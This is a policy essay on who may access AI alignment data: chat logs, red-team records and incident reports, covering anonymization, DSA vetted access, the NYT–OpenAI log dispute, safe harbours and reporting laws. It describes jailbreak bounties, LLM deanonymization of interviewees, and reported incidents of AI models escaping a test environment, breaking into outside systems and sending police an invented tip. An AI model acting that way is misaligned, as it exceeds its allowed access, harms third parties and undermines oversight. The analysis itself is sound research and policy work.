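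Most people get their data with a download button rather than a legal letter. ChatGPT's export contains conversations, account details and the user's ratings of answers. Claude's contains conversations, account details and projects, and Google provides Gemini activity through Takeout. The driver would find the wrong answer about ibuprofen in these files, along with the thumbs-down if the export came from ChatGPT. The files wouldn't show whether the developer had trained on the exchange or how a contractor had judged it.

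### How anonymous is a chat without a name?

If nobody can identify the people in a log, the GDPR no longer applies, and a developer could publish the log. Developers usually try to anonymize logs with software that removes names, addresses and account numbers.

People disclose a lot of personal information in passing. In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2024) studied real conversations with OpenAI's models and found identifying details in 48% of the translation requests and 16% of the code-editing requests. Someone who wants a letter translated will often paste in the whole thing, including details about its writer. The study also found that software that looks for identifiers misses sensitive subjects, such as drug use, when they are mentioned without a name or number.

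*A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin et al., 2025) measured how much an attacker can learn from redacted text. Its hypothetical attacker knows a few ordinary facts about someone, uses them to find the matching redacted record, and reads the rest. The researchers tested a commercial redaction tool from Microsoft on descriptions of patients from medical exam questions, and it failed to protect 74% of the information. Adding random noise to the text gave better protection but made the text much less useful.

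Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, tested whether language models could identify people in anonymized interviews. Anthropic's AI system had interviewed 1,250 professionals, and the company published the interviews after removing identifying details. Li gave 24 of the interviews with scientists to widely available language models that could search the web. The models linked six to particular scientific works, which in some cases identified the interviewee. Scientists are easier to find than most people because they publish their work, so the rate for ordinary chats is probably lower. But the attack needed no special skill and will get easier as models improve, and nobody can recall a data set that thousands of people have downloaded.

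Removing names from conversation logs is worth doing, but it isn't enough to justify publishing large numbers of private chats. It works better when the people who receive the logs have promised not to identify anyone and someone can check that they keep that promise.

### Four ways for logs to reach researchers

| Route | Who decides | What researchers see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donation | Each user | Full conversations | Donors aren't typical users |
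| Published aggregates | The developer | Totals and summaries | Nobody outside can check them |
| Vetted access | A regulator | Potentially a random sample, on a secure server | Slow, and limited to certain services and risks |
| Court order | A judge | Nothing, unless they work for one of the parties | Serves the lawsuit and not the public |

The best-known collection of donated conversations is WildChat. To build it, Zhao and colleagues (2024) offered free use of OpenAI's models to people who agreed to let the researchers publish their conversations. They collected a million conversations from about 200,000 internet addresses, and a 2025 version has about 4.8 million. Anyone can download most of these, but researchers have to apply for access to the roughly 1.5 million that a filter marked as toxic, which are presumably among the most useful for safety work.

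WildChat's users weren't typical. They found the service on a website for AI developers, and Zhao and colleagues suspected that some came because it didn't require an account. More than a tenth of the conversations were toxic.

A much bigger collection wouldn't solve this problem. OpenAI said in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. If one in 10,000 donated their chats, researchers would have 120,000 donors, far more than most surveys. Suppose 10% of all users ask about their health, but these users are half as likely as others to donate. Health questions would then appear in only 5.3% of donors' logs. The margin of error from chance would be about 0.13 percentage points, so the estimate would look precise but be almost 50% too low. Researchers can correct for differences in age or country if they know the makeup of the whole user base, but they can't easily correct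 for people withholding chats out of embarrassment.

Donation is better for detecting a failure than for measuring how common it is. One donated log is enough to show that an assistant gave dangerous advice about warfarin. The GDPR also lets donors get their logs without the developer's agreement, so researchers can study matters that a developer would prefer not to investigate.

Developers can count failures across all their logs, and some publish the results. Anthropic's Clio (Tamkin and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to summarise each conversation and groups similar summaries. A model describes each group without private details, and the system drops groups that contain too few people. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji and colleagues used automated classifiers so that nobody on the research team had to read users' messages. They excluded people who had opted out of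 training, so even a developer's own figures may not cover everybody.

Figures that AI companies publish about their users' conversations can be valuable. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. Outsiders could not have produced this estimate themselves, but they also could not check it or find out how it would change under a different definition.

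Publishing only grouped conversation data to protect privacy can also hide the rare failures that matter most for alignment. If an assistant gives a certain kind of dangerous advice once in 200,000 conversations, a sample of a million will contain about five cases. A system that publishes only groups of at least 100 conversations would leave them out. The developer could search for them specifically, but it would have to decide to do so and then to publish the results.

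### Vetted access, and whether it covers chatbots

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, regulators rather than companies decide which researchers can get data from the largest online services. The Act places extra duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and Article 40(4) lets researchers apply to a national regulator for these services' data. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can protect the data and promise to publish their results for free. They must also need the data to study "systemic risks" in the EU, which include risks to public health, or what the company is doing about them.

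If the regulator approves, it tells the company to provide the data. The company has 15 days to object that it doesn't have the data or that access would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. If it objects, it must suggest an alternative, and the regulator then decides. This procedure is better than the Data Act's, which lets a company withhold trade secrets while the two sides argue about safeguards. The regulator can also require researchers to work on a secure server and take away only their results. That suits chats well, because researchers can examine the text without holding a copy they could lose.

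On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine", making it the first chatbot designated under the Digital Services Act (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Researchers therefore can't yet use Article 40 to demand ChatGPT's data.

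It is also unclear which conversations they will be able to request. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, but many conversations involve no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, but the Commission hasn't settled the question. If the driver had asked ChatGPT about ibuprofen at home and it had searched the web, the log would probably be available, but OpenAI could object if ChatGPT had answered without searching. The car's assistant is a separate service, so its logs would be unavailable even if it ran on the same model.

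Article 40(12) lets a wider group of researchers, including those at non-profit organisations, collect data that is already public on a service's interface. This does not cover private chats. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access to study a related product, Google's AI summaries, and investigate whether they take readers away from news sites.

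They also think OpenAI could eventually become a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act if it meets the thresholds. The Act requires a gatekeeper's search engine to share anonymised query and click data with rival search engines on fair terms, so competitors as well as researchers might then get some of ChatGPT's data.

Article 40 might still frustrate alignment researchers. To study how often assistants flatter their users, for example, they would have to present flattery as a systemic risk. They also have to ask for specific data, which is difficult when only the company knows what it records. Even so, they might get a random sample of logs under Article 40, whereas the Data Act gives them no right to request one.

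### The New York Times and the 20 million chats

The largest known disclosure of chat logs to a company's opponents came from a lawsuit that The New York Times filed against OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in December 2023 for using the newspaper's articles to build ChatGPT. Other news organisations joined the case. The publishers wanted the logs to find out how often ChatGPT reproduced their work.

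In May 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling the evidence, ordered OpenAI to keep as evidence logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted themselves. OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended that September, but it still had to keep the logs it had already saved.

*When Chats Become Evidence* (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2026) recounts the next dispute, which was over disclosure. In July 2025 the publishers asked for a sample of 120 million logs, out of tens of billions. OpenAI offered 20 million with identifying details removed, and the publishers accepted. In October OpenAI instead proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work.

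OpenAI argued in its *Memorandum of Law* (2025) that the publishers had conceded that more than 99.99% of the chats were unrelated to their copying claims, which would leave fewer than 2,000 relevant chats out of 20 million. On 7 November, Wang nevertheless ordered OpenAI to hand over the whole sample, because conversations without any copying could also matter to OpenAI's fair use defence. She relied on three safeguards: the reduced number of logs, the removal of identifying details, and a court order restricting what the parties may do with the evidence. She refused to reconsider in December, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports her view that OpenAI hadn't shown how the disclosure put users' privacy at risk.

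District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the orders on 5 January 2026. OpenAI had cited a case about secret wiretaps, but Stein replied that ChatGPT's users had given OpenAI their data voluntarily. That fairly describes most users, but not people like the husband on warfarin, whom someone else mentioned in a chat.

The reason for disclosing the whole sample applies to research too, because a researcher calculating how often an assistant fails also needs the conversations in which it did well. As Data Privacy and Security Insider points out, a company that runs the search controls the tools and decides what counts as a match, so the other side can't tell what the search missed.

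The publishers now say that the sample was of little use. On 9 July 2026 they asked the court to punish OpenAI for hiding and destroying evidence, as O'Brien and Noveck (2026), in *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, reported. Darth Sahara (2026), in *OpenAI оказалась под угрозой жёстких санкций из-за сокрытия улик*, a Russian summary of the dispute, lists the main allegations:

- OpenAI made about 19 billion automatic redactions in the 20 million chats, leaving them almost unusable.
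- It already had two de-identified samples, of about 10 million and 78 million conversations, and had searched them while telling the court that such searches were extremely difficult.
- It deleted or compressed billions of logs that it should have kept.

OpenAI calls the allegations "blatantly false" and says the publishers want access to irrelevant private chats, according to World IP Review's *NYT accuses OpenAI of lying and destroying evidence*. If the first figure is right, OpenAI made an average of 950 redactions per conversation. Real anonymity might require such heavy redaction, because models can easily identify people from small details, but it might also be a way to comply with an order while disclosing as little as possible. An outsider can't tell which without seeing the original chats, which is another argument for letting approved people read the text on a secure server.

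The request for sanctions appears to be undecided. The judge had also not ruled on fair use by early November, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*. Whatever the outcome, safety researchers who aren't working for either side learn almost nothing from the 20 million chats because of the restrictions on the evidence.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

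Developers in the EU already train on personal data without consent by relying on legitimate interest, though lawyers dispute how far they can go. The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would add an Article 88c to the GDPR, letting companies treat the "development and operation of an AI system" as a legitimate interest, according to Taylor Wessing's *The EC's Digital Omnibus proposal* (2025). A company would still have to weigh that interest against people's rights. It would also have to limit the data it used and give everyone an unconditional right to object, according to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*.

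At first, national governments explicitly opposed the new article in a compromise text of 15 April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. In October they approved a version of it, now called Article 88bis.

The privacy campaign group noyb, in *AI* (2026), calls this "digital expropriation" and argues that the text would make almost any use of personal data for AI lawful, including the use of chats that people wrote years ago. Cornelißen sees the text as less drastic, since companies would still have to carry out the balancing test. That seems the better reading of the legal ground, because a company can have a recognised interest that doesn't outweigh the user's. But noyb has a point about safeguards. The governments' version refers to the GDPR's existing right to object, which is much harder to use than an unconditional right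 would be, because people generally have to give reasons based on their own situation and the company can refuse if it has compelling grounds.

Health data would get a separate exception, which Cornelißen explains would let it remain in training data only if the company had not collected it on purpose. A company that found such data would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties. Oddly, in the warfarin case, the exception might cover a developer that trained on millions of mixed chats and unintentionally included a few health details, but not one that deliberately gathered drivers' questions about medicines to stop its assistant giving dangerous advice. The second developer would then need explicit consent or some other ground.

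The governments kept the current definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to narrow, but added a rule that data with names replaced by codes doesn't count as personal for a recipient who can't identify the people behind it. That could make it easier to give logs to a university. But the rule would depend on the recipient being unable to identify people, and Li's experiment suggests that many recipients could identify some people with an ordinary AI model and an internet connection.

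The Omnibus might also make it harder for users to donate their chat logs. The Commission proposed changing Article 12(5) of the GDPR so that companies could refuse abusive access requests, and the governments' version would also make it easier to refuse unfounded or excessive ones. In a joint opinion in February 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor supported clearer rules on abuse but objected to defining it by whether people wanted their data for something other than data protection. Donating a year of chats to a university is one such purpose. If the final law treats this as abuse, developers could refuse the requests that let researchers obtain logs without the developers' permission.

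## Red-team records and who may see them

Red-team records raise fewer privacy problems than conversation logs, because testers usually make up the questions. The driver's log reveals that a real person takes warfarin, but the fifty rephrasings the developer's testers wrote afterwards don't describe a real person. The bigger worry is that someone who sees the records will use the attacks in them.

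### Why the details matter

A complete red-team record contains the exact prompt, the system's reply, a severity rating, the model version, and what the developer did to fix the failure. With the exact prompt, an engineer can reproduce the failure, check whether another model has the same fault, and test a repair. An attacker can use the same prompt to repeat the attack. A vague record, such as "the assistant sometimes gives unsafe advice about blood thinners", is safe to publish but gives the engineer little help in reproducing or repairing the failure.

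Some details become less dangerous with time. Once the developer has fixed the fault, the prompt no longer works on that model, although it may still work on others, including older downloaded models that nobody can recall. The reply can stay dangerous, because an explanation of how to make a toxin is just as useful to a poisoner after the fix. The assistant's reply about ibuprofen, however, is only bad advice that any pharmacist could correct, so the developer would have little safety reason to hide it.

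A good record also includes the attempts that failed. The developer in the warfarin case kept only the successful ones. If six of fifty attempts succeeded, an outsider who sees only those six can't tell whether the assistant gave way 12% of the time or nearly always.

A red-team record that lists a failure as fixed also means little unless it includes how many times the developer tested the fix. Suppose the developer repairs the model, runs each of the six prompts once more and gets six safe answers. If every run has the same chance p of failing, the chance of six safe answers is (1 − p)⁶, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 39%. The repaired assistant could therefore still fail a third of the time. After 300 safe answers in a row, the same calculation rules out a failure rate much above 1%.

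### What each tester may publish

Employees and paid contractors have the least freedom. Like the contractor who compared the warfarin answers, they usually work under confidentiality clauses, so they can't publish an attack even if the developer ignores it. Whistleblower laws may protect someone who reports a danger to an authority. But *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists weak whistleblower protection among ten gaps in the country's AI safety rules.

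Outside experts invited by a developer work under its conditions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that would make the model answer five questions about biological safety without triggering moderation. OpenAI vetted the applicants and required them to keep all prompts, answers, findings and communications confidential. The successor programme, on GPT-5.6, still requires a confidentiality agreement.

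Keeping prompts and answers secret is easy to defend when they concern biological weapons. A confidentiality clause that also covers findings and communications is harder to defend, because it might stop a tester who reported a serious flaw from saying that they had waited months for a repair.

Uninvited researchers, by contrast, hold their own copy of the record and haven't promised to keep it secret. But they need an account for testing, and the developer can suspend it. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that the terms of most large developers prohibited much of this research, including attempts to get round a model's safeguards. They knew of OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspending accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image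 generator reproduced other people's work.

Longpre and colleagues also reported that some researchers adapt by choosing milder attacks than the ones they think matter most, sharing their results only with close contacts, or waiting to see what happens to whoever goes first. Much of the work focused on Meta's Llama models, which researchers could download and attack without risking an account. This evidence comes from informal conversations among people who did such research. It leaves out anyone who gave up the idea, so it could understate the problem.

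### Safe harbours

Longpre and colleagues want developers to make two promises to researchers who act in good faith. The first, a legal safe harbour, is not to sue them. The second, a technical safe harbour, is to make all reasonable efforts not to penalise their accounts, and to offer an appeal if they suspend one. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, leave other people's data alone, and keep details of the flaws confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Anyone who followed the rules would qualify, whether or not the company had chosen them. The company wouldn't make the final decision on who had acted in good faith, a power that Meta and Anthropic reserved at the time.

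One objection is that researchers and attackers type the same prompts. A court can handle this by looking at what the person did afterwards, such as whether they reported the flaw or sold it, but a company may have only minutes to decide whether to suspend an account. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities and non-profits vet researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse, or that an independent body help to review suspensions afterwards. Vetting seems better for prompts about biological weapons, because an appeal would come after an impostor already had the answer. For medical advice about warfarin, an appeal would be enough, and people without a university's backing, like the artist, could use it too.

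A company's promise can't prevent a criminal prosecution, and some researchers also feared US copyright law. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans breaking the technical locks on copyrighted works, and bypassing a chatbot's safeguards seemed like it might count. The Copyright Office considers exemptions every three years, and in 2024 it considered a request to exempt research into the trustworthiness of AI systems. HPC and Joint Academic Researchers (2024), who supported the exemption, cited an open letter in which more than 350 researchers and professionals described the legal risk as a deterrent. NTIA, a US government agency that advises on these requests, supported allowing the research.

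The Copyright Office refused the proposed exemption for AI security research. Petitioners have to prove their case by a "preponderance of the evidence" (U.S. Copyright Office, 2024), meaning that it is more likely true than not. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, the head of the Office, Shira Perlmutter, thought the harm came from companies' control of their platforms, not from Section 1201. Another official, quoted in IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024), said the refusal wasn't a judgement on the research itself.

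Supporters of the exemption welcomed part of this reasoning. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office* says it confirms that the usual research techniques don't violate Section 1201. Perlmutter's point also seems right within its limits, because a copyright exemption wouldn't reopen a suspended account. Researchers still have to worry about breach of contract and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law against unauthorised access to computers.

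OpenAI extended its safe harbour to some model safety research after seeing a draft of Longpre and colleagues' proposal, but Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found no major developer that offered outside testers comprehensive protection. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs reward programmes for people who find software flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that any company can adopt. CyberScoop reports that this safe harbour builds on a US Justice Department policy against prosecuting good-faith security research, and extends similar protection to people who study AI safety and unintended behaviour.

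In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a public reward programme for safety problems that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities. This gives researchers somewhere to send a report and a reason to do so. But the company still decides which flaws are in scope.

Reporting a flaw to one company may also not be enough. If five carmakers license the same language model, a researcher who tells one of them about the warfarin answer hasn't warned the other four. Software security uses a shared catalogue for this, called CVE, which gives each publicly known vulnerability a number so that everyone can refer to it. OpenAI lists its confirmed CVE entries on a public page with links to its advisories, and credits the finder on request.

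Wrong medical advice isn't a security vulnerability, so it probably wouldn't get a CVE number. A similar catalogue for AI flaws could list the affected model, the kind of failure and whether the developer had fixed it, and withhold the prompt until the flaw was fixed. Deciding what counts as one flaw would be difficult, though. The testers' rephrasings might all expose a single gap in the model's knowledge of drug interactions, or several weaknesses that need separate repairs.

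### What developers and governments exchange

Developers used to publish more of this material. In 2022, Anthropic released almost 39,000 attacks that paid crowdworkers had made on its research models, with full transcripts and ratings of how well each attack had worked. The release gave outsiders many examples to study. It carried little risk for Anthropic because the public couldn't yet use the models. Publishing working attacks on an assistant with hundreds of millions of users would be riskier because people could use them.

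Large developers now privately share information about attacks on their models through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Its director, Meserole (2026), told Congress that it has six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reports that all the Forum's members signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* says the agreement covers flaws in models, threats from people trying to break into or manipulate them, and worrying capabilities, such as help with weapons.

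The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have since exchanged collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. They have also used the agreement to develop sets of test questions for risky biological and cyber requests. The update gives no figures for how many flaws members shared or repaired as a result, so it is hard to tell how much the exchange has improved safety. The Forum concentrates on large-scale dangers, so a flaw such as a wrong answer about ibuprofen might never come up there.

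OpenAI and Anthropic tried another method in the summer of 2025. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and both published their findings that August. They gave each other access to their models, so neither had to hand over its archive of attacks. Such an exchange can reveal flaws that a developer's own testers missed. It works less well for checking whether a developer has dealt honestly with flaws it already knows about, because those are recorded in the archive.

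Government testers work in much the same way. The UK's AI Security Institute continues to test the most capable models before release, according to a minister's reply of 3 December in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026). The institute creates its own red-team record when it attacks a model, but this doesn't entitle it to see the developer's.

The institute depends on developers' goodwill even for access to the models. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warns that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access before release, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety. It lists the lack of a legal power to demand access as another of the ten gaps. In 2024 the equivalent US institute also got access through agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. A developer that found the testing inconvenient could presumably decline to renew its agreement.

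### Seeing everything and publishing little

METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, has had some of the deepest outside access to a developer's internal information. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it has begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". It explains that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can instead study the evidence and publish their conclusions.

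METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows the strengths and limits of this arrangement. METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, not attacks on a model, but an evaluator reading red-team records could easily face the same terms. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so, and whether its findings depended heavily on the missing material.

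METR published its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

The access was still useful. METR wrote its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) under the same terms. It agreed that the company's models had posed little catastrophic risk in July, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. That criticism would have been much harder to make from public documents alone, and Anthropic's right to redact evidence didn't stop METR from publishing it.

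But nobody else can check METR's reasoning. The chair of the House of Commons committee asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), the chair, replied the same day that a reason not to publish the material isn't a reason to withhold it from a committee that will keep it confidential, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

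Byrne's argument is stronger, provided the committee can keep the report confidential. If Anthropic doubts that, it could ask the MPs to read the report in a supervised room.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) goes further and argues for publishing the evidence itself. Cotra thinks the science of AI risk is too young for evaluators to certify a company's claims, because nobody has agreed on what to measure or how. The assessment of Anthropic supports this. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to read it, which makes a second reader particularly valuable.

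Access to red-team records requires a compromise, because publishing all the evidence would sometimes mean publishing a working attack. Developers and evaluators could let a third party decide disputed redactions, as a regulator does when a company objects to a researcher's request under the Digital Services Act. An evaluator such as METR could then argue that a passage reveals nothing a rival could use, and wouldn't have to accept the developer's answer.

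### Who should see which part

Exclusive control keeps attacks away from criminals but leaves each developer to discover the same flaws for itself. Making that control a property right would add very little, because someone who plans to build a weapon won't be put off by the risk of being sued for copying a database. Open publication lets everyone learn, but nobody can withdraw a dangerous text once people have downloaded it. Tiered access avoids choosing between exclusive control and open publication by giving different people different parts of the record.

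The table sets out one way to divide it. It assumes that the authorities have staff who can handle dangerous material.

| Part of the record | Public | Vetted researchers | Other developers | Authorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of failure and severity | Yes, after a fix or a fixed deadline | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of attempts and successes | Yes, with the severity rating | Yes | Yes | Yes |
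| Model version | Once it is released | Yes | Once it is released | Yes |
| Exact prompt | After a fix, if misuse could do little harm | Yes, on a secure server if it is dangerous | Yes, if their models may have the same flaw | On request |
| System's reply | Only if the text is low-risk | Only if the study needs it | A description is usually enough | Specialist staff only |
| Fix | Whether it worked, and how often the developer checked | Full details | The general method | Full details |

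Under this scheme, the public would eventually see nearly all of the warfarin record. For an attack that produced instructions for a toxin, the public would see the kind of failure, its severity, the counts and whether the fix worked.

A developer could get around the scheme by exaggerating the danger of an embarrassing record to keep it out of the public tier, or by giving the failure a low severity rating so that nobody looks at it. Publishing the finder's rating next to the developer's would make this easier to spot. Even an honest summary can help attackers a little by showing them where to look, which is a reason to delay publication until the failure is fixed. The deadline is also important because without it, a developer could delay publication by putting off the repair.

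Vetted researchers can leak the records they receive, including through theft. Suppose each organisation with a copy has a 2% chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. With five organisations, the chance of at least one leak is about 10%, and with fifty it is 64%. Even specialist organisations face this risk. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May. In the May incident, they tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection left exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive but treated both incidents as near misses. Keeping the records on a secure server, like those proposed for private chats, reduces the number of copies that could leak.

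Vetting can also lead to favouritism. Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression among researchers that knowing people at OpenAI made it easier to get into its access programmes. A developer that picks the researchers can exclude its critics without refusing any request for records.

Competition law restricts what developers may share with rivals. An attack prompt contains technical information, not prices, and in a 2014 policy statement the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. But a full red-team record may name an unreleased model and describe what it can do, from which a rival could learn what is coming and roughly when. Developers who discuss a flaw might also agree to hold back their products until all of them have fixed it. That could be good for safety, but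 a competition authority might see it as an agreement to restrict supply.

The Frontier Model Forum says its system ensures "antitrust compliance" but doesn't explain how. Removing the names of unreleased models and barring any discussion of launch dates would be sensible precautions. Membership is also a competition problem, because if the shared attacks help developers make safer products, companies outside the group and their users are at a disadvantage. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other developers of advanced AI. Admitting any developer that can protect the material would be legally safer and more useful.

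Authorities might misuse the records too. An intelligence agency could keep a working attack for its own operations instead of pressing the developer to fix the model, so the body that receives dangerous prompts should be separate from the agencies that might want to use them. A more ordinary risk is that regulators would treat every recorded failure as evidence of wrongdoing, which would give developers a reason to test less or record less.

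Slides from the Forum, hosted by NIST, the US standards agency, separate voluntary sharing of information about flaws from incident reports, which companies send to an authority after something has gone wrong. Keeping the two separate would let a regulator punish a developer for ignoring a known flaw but not for looking for flaws.

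## Incident data and the duty to report it

Companies have more reason to hide incident data than any other kind of alignment data, because it shows what their products did to people. Suppose the carmaker finds that its assistant has given the dangerous ibuprofen answer to several drivers. A warning would help other carmakers that license the same model, but the carmaker would risk lawsuits and bad publicity by giving one.

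Suppose disclosure would cost the carmaker €400,000 in claims and lost sales. If it keeps quiet, there is a 20% chance that the fault comes out anyway and costs it €1 million. Silence would then cost €200,000 on average, so the carmaker saves money by keeping quiet, even if a warning would save the other companies €5 million.

The carmaker would struggle to sell the warning to other companies, because it can't advertise an incident report without revealing that it had an incident, and each buyer would rather somebody else paid. An exclusive right to the file wouldn't help, because the carmaker already controls it.

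Individual access rights don't solve the problem either. The driver can request their own complaint but not the other drivers' complaints, which show the pattern. People also have to know that a record exists before they can ask for it. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent an invented tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The police didn't know until Anthropic told them 81 days later, so they couldn't have requested the record before then.

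A legal duty to report can make disclosure cheaper than concealment. In the carmaker's case, the fine for concealment would have to exceed €1 million, or €7 million if the chance of discovery were 5% instead of 20%. A reporting duty therefore needs either large fines or outsiders with a reasonable chance of discovering what a company left out.

### The EU's two reporting duties

These duties are recent. In July 2025, only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

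Article 73 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI systems, applies to providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or border control. They must report serious incidents to the national authority that supervises product safety. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition, which covers incidents that directly or indirectly lead to:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
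- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Providers must report once they establish that the system probably caused the harm, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. *EU AI Act Serious Incident Reporting*, a practical guide, gives shorter limits of ten days for a death and two days for the most severe or widespread cases. A provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

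It is unclear whether anyone has to comply with Article 73 yet. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives its starting date as 2 August 2026. But SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone the rules for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for most such systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts and toys. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, gives the 2027 date for another high-risk duty, so the Commission is evidently working to the new timetable.

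Neither SCL nor Loyens & Loeff's *Digital omnibus on AI agreement* lists Article 73 among the postponed provisions, so Article 73's formal date may be unchanged. A provider could still argue that it has nothing to report until the rules defining high-risk systems apply.

The EU's other duty, under Article 55, clearly applies already. Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (roughly, the most capable ones) must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the deadline as "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets deadlines of two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

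Lawyers disagree about how far this duty extends. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into some systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI reported the break-in to the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, think this incident was reportable but future ones may not be. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, is less sure that the law required even this report. One difficulty is that the definition focuses on harm, and a break-in during an internal test may not cause any of the listed kinds.

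The AI Office also asked about an Anthropic model that had gained access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying Euronews, reports that the office found the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information. Uuk reports that the Commission asked how many incidents had happened and where the EU was affected. So months after the incidents, a regulator with legal powers still had to ask the companies for a count. By early December it was assessing their replies. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that investigations could open that month and lead to fines of up to 3% of annual sales.

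### California and New York

California's SB 53 has required developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" since January 2026. These include a death or injury caused by loss of control of a model or by tampering with its weights, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A model deceiving its developer to evade controls also counts, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A California Assembly analysis describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

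The developer must notify the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or an authority such as the police within 24 hours if danger is imminent. Members of the public can file reports too. The text of the law on Counsel Stack, a legal database, requires a report to include only four things: the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model.

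The public can't obtain these reports through records requests. The state will share them with the legislature and the governor, possibly after removing what companies call trade secrets (CalMatters, 2025). The office must also produce anonymised annual summaries (Fisher Phillips, *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models*). The first is due on 1 January 2027 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*).

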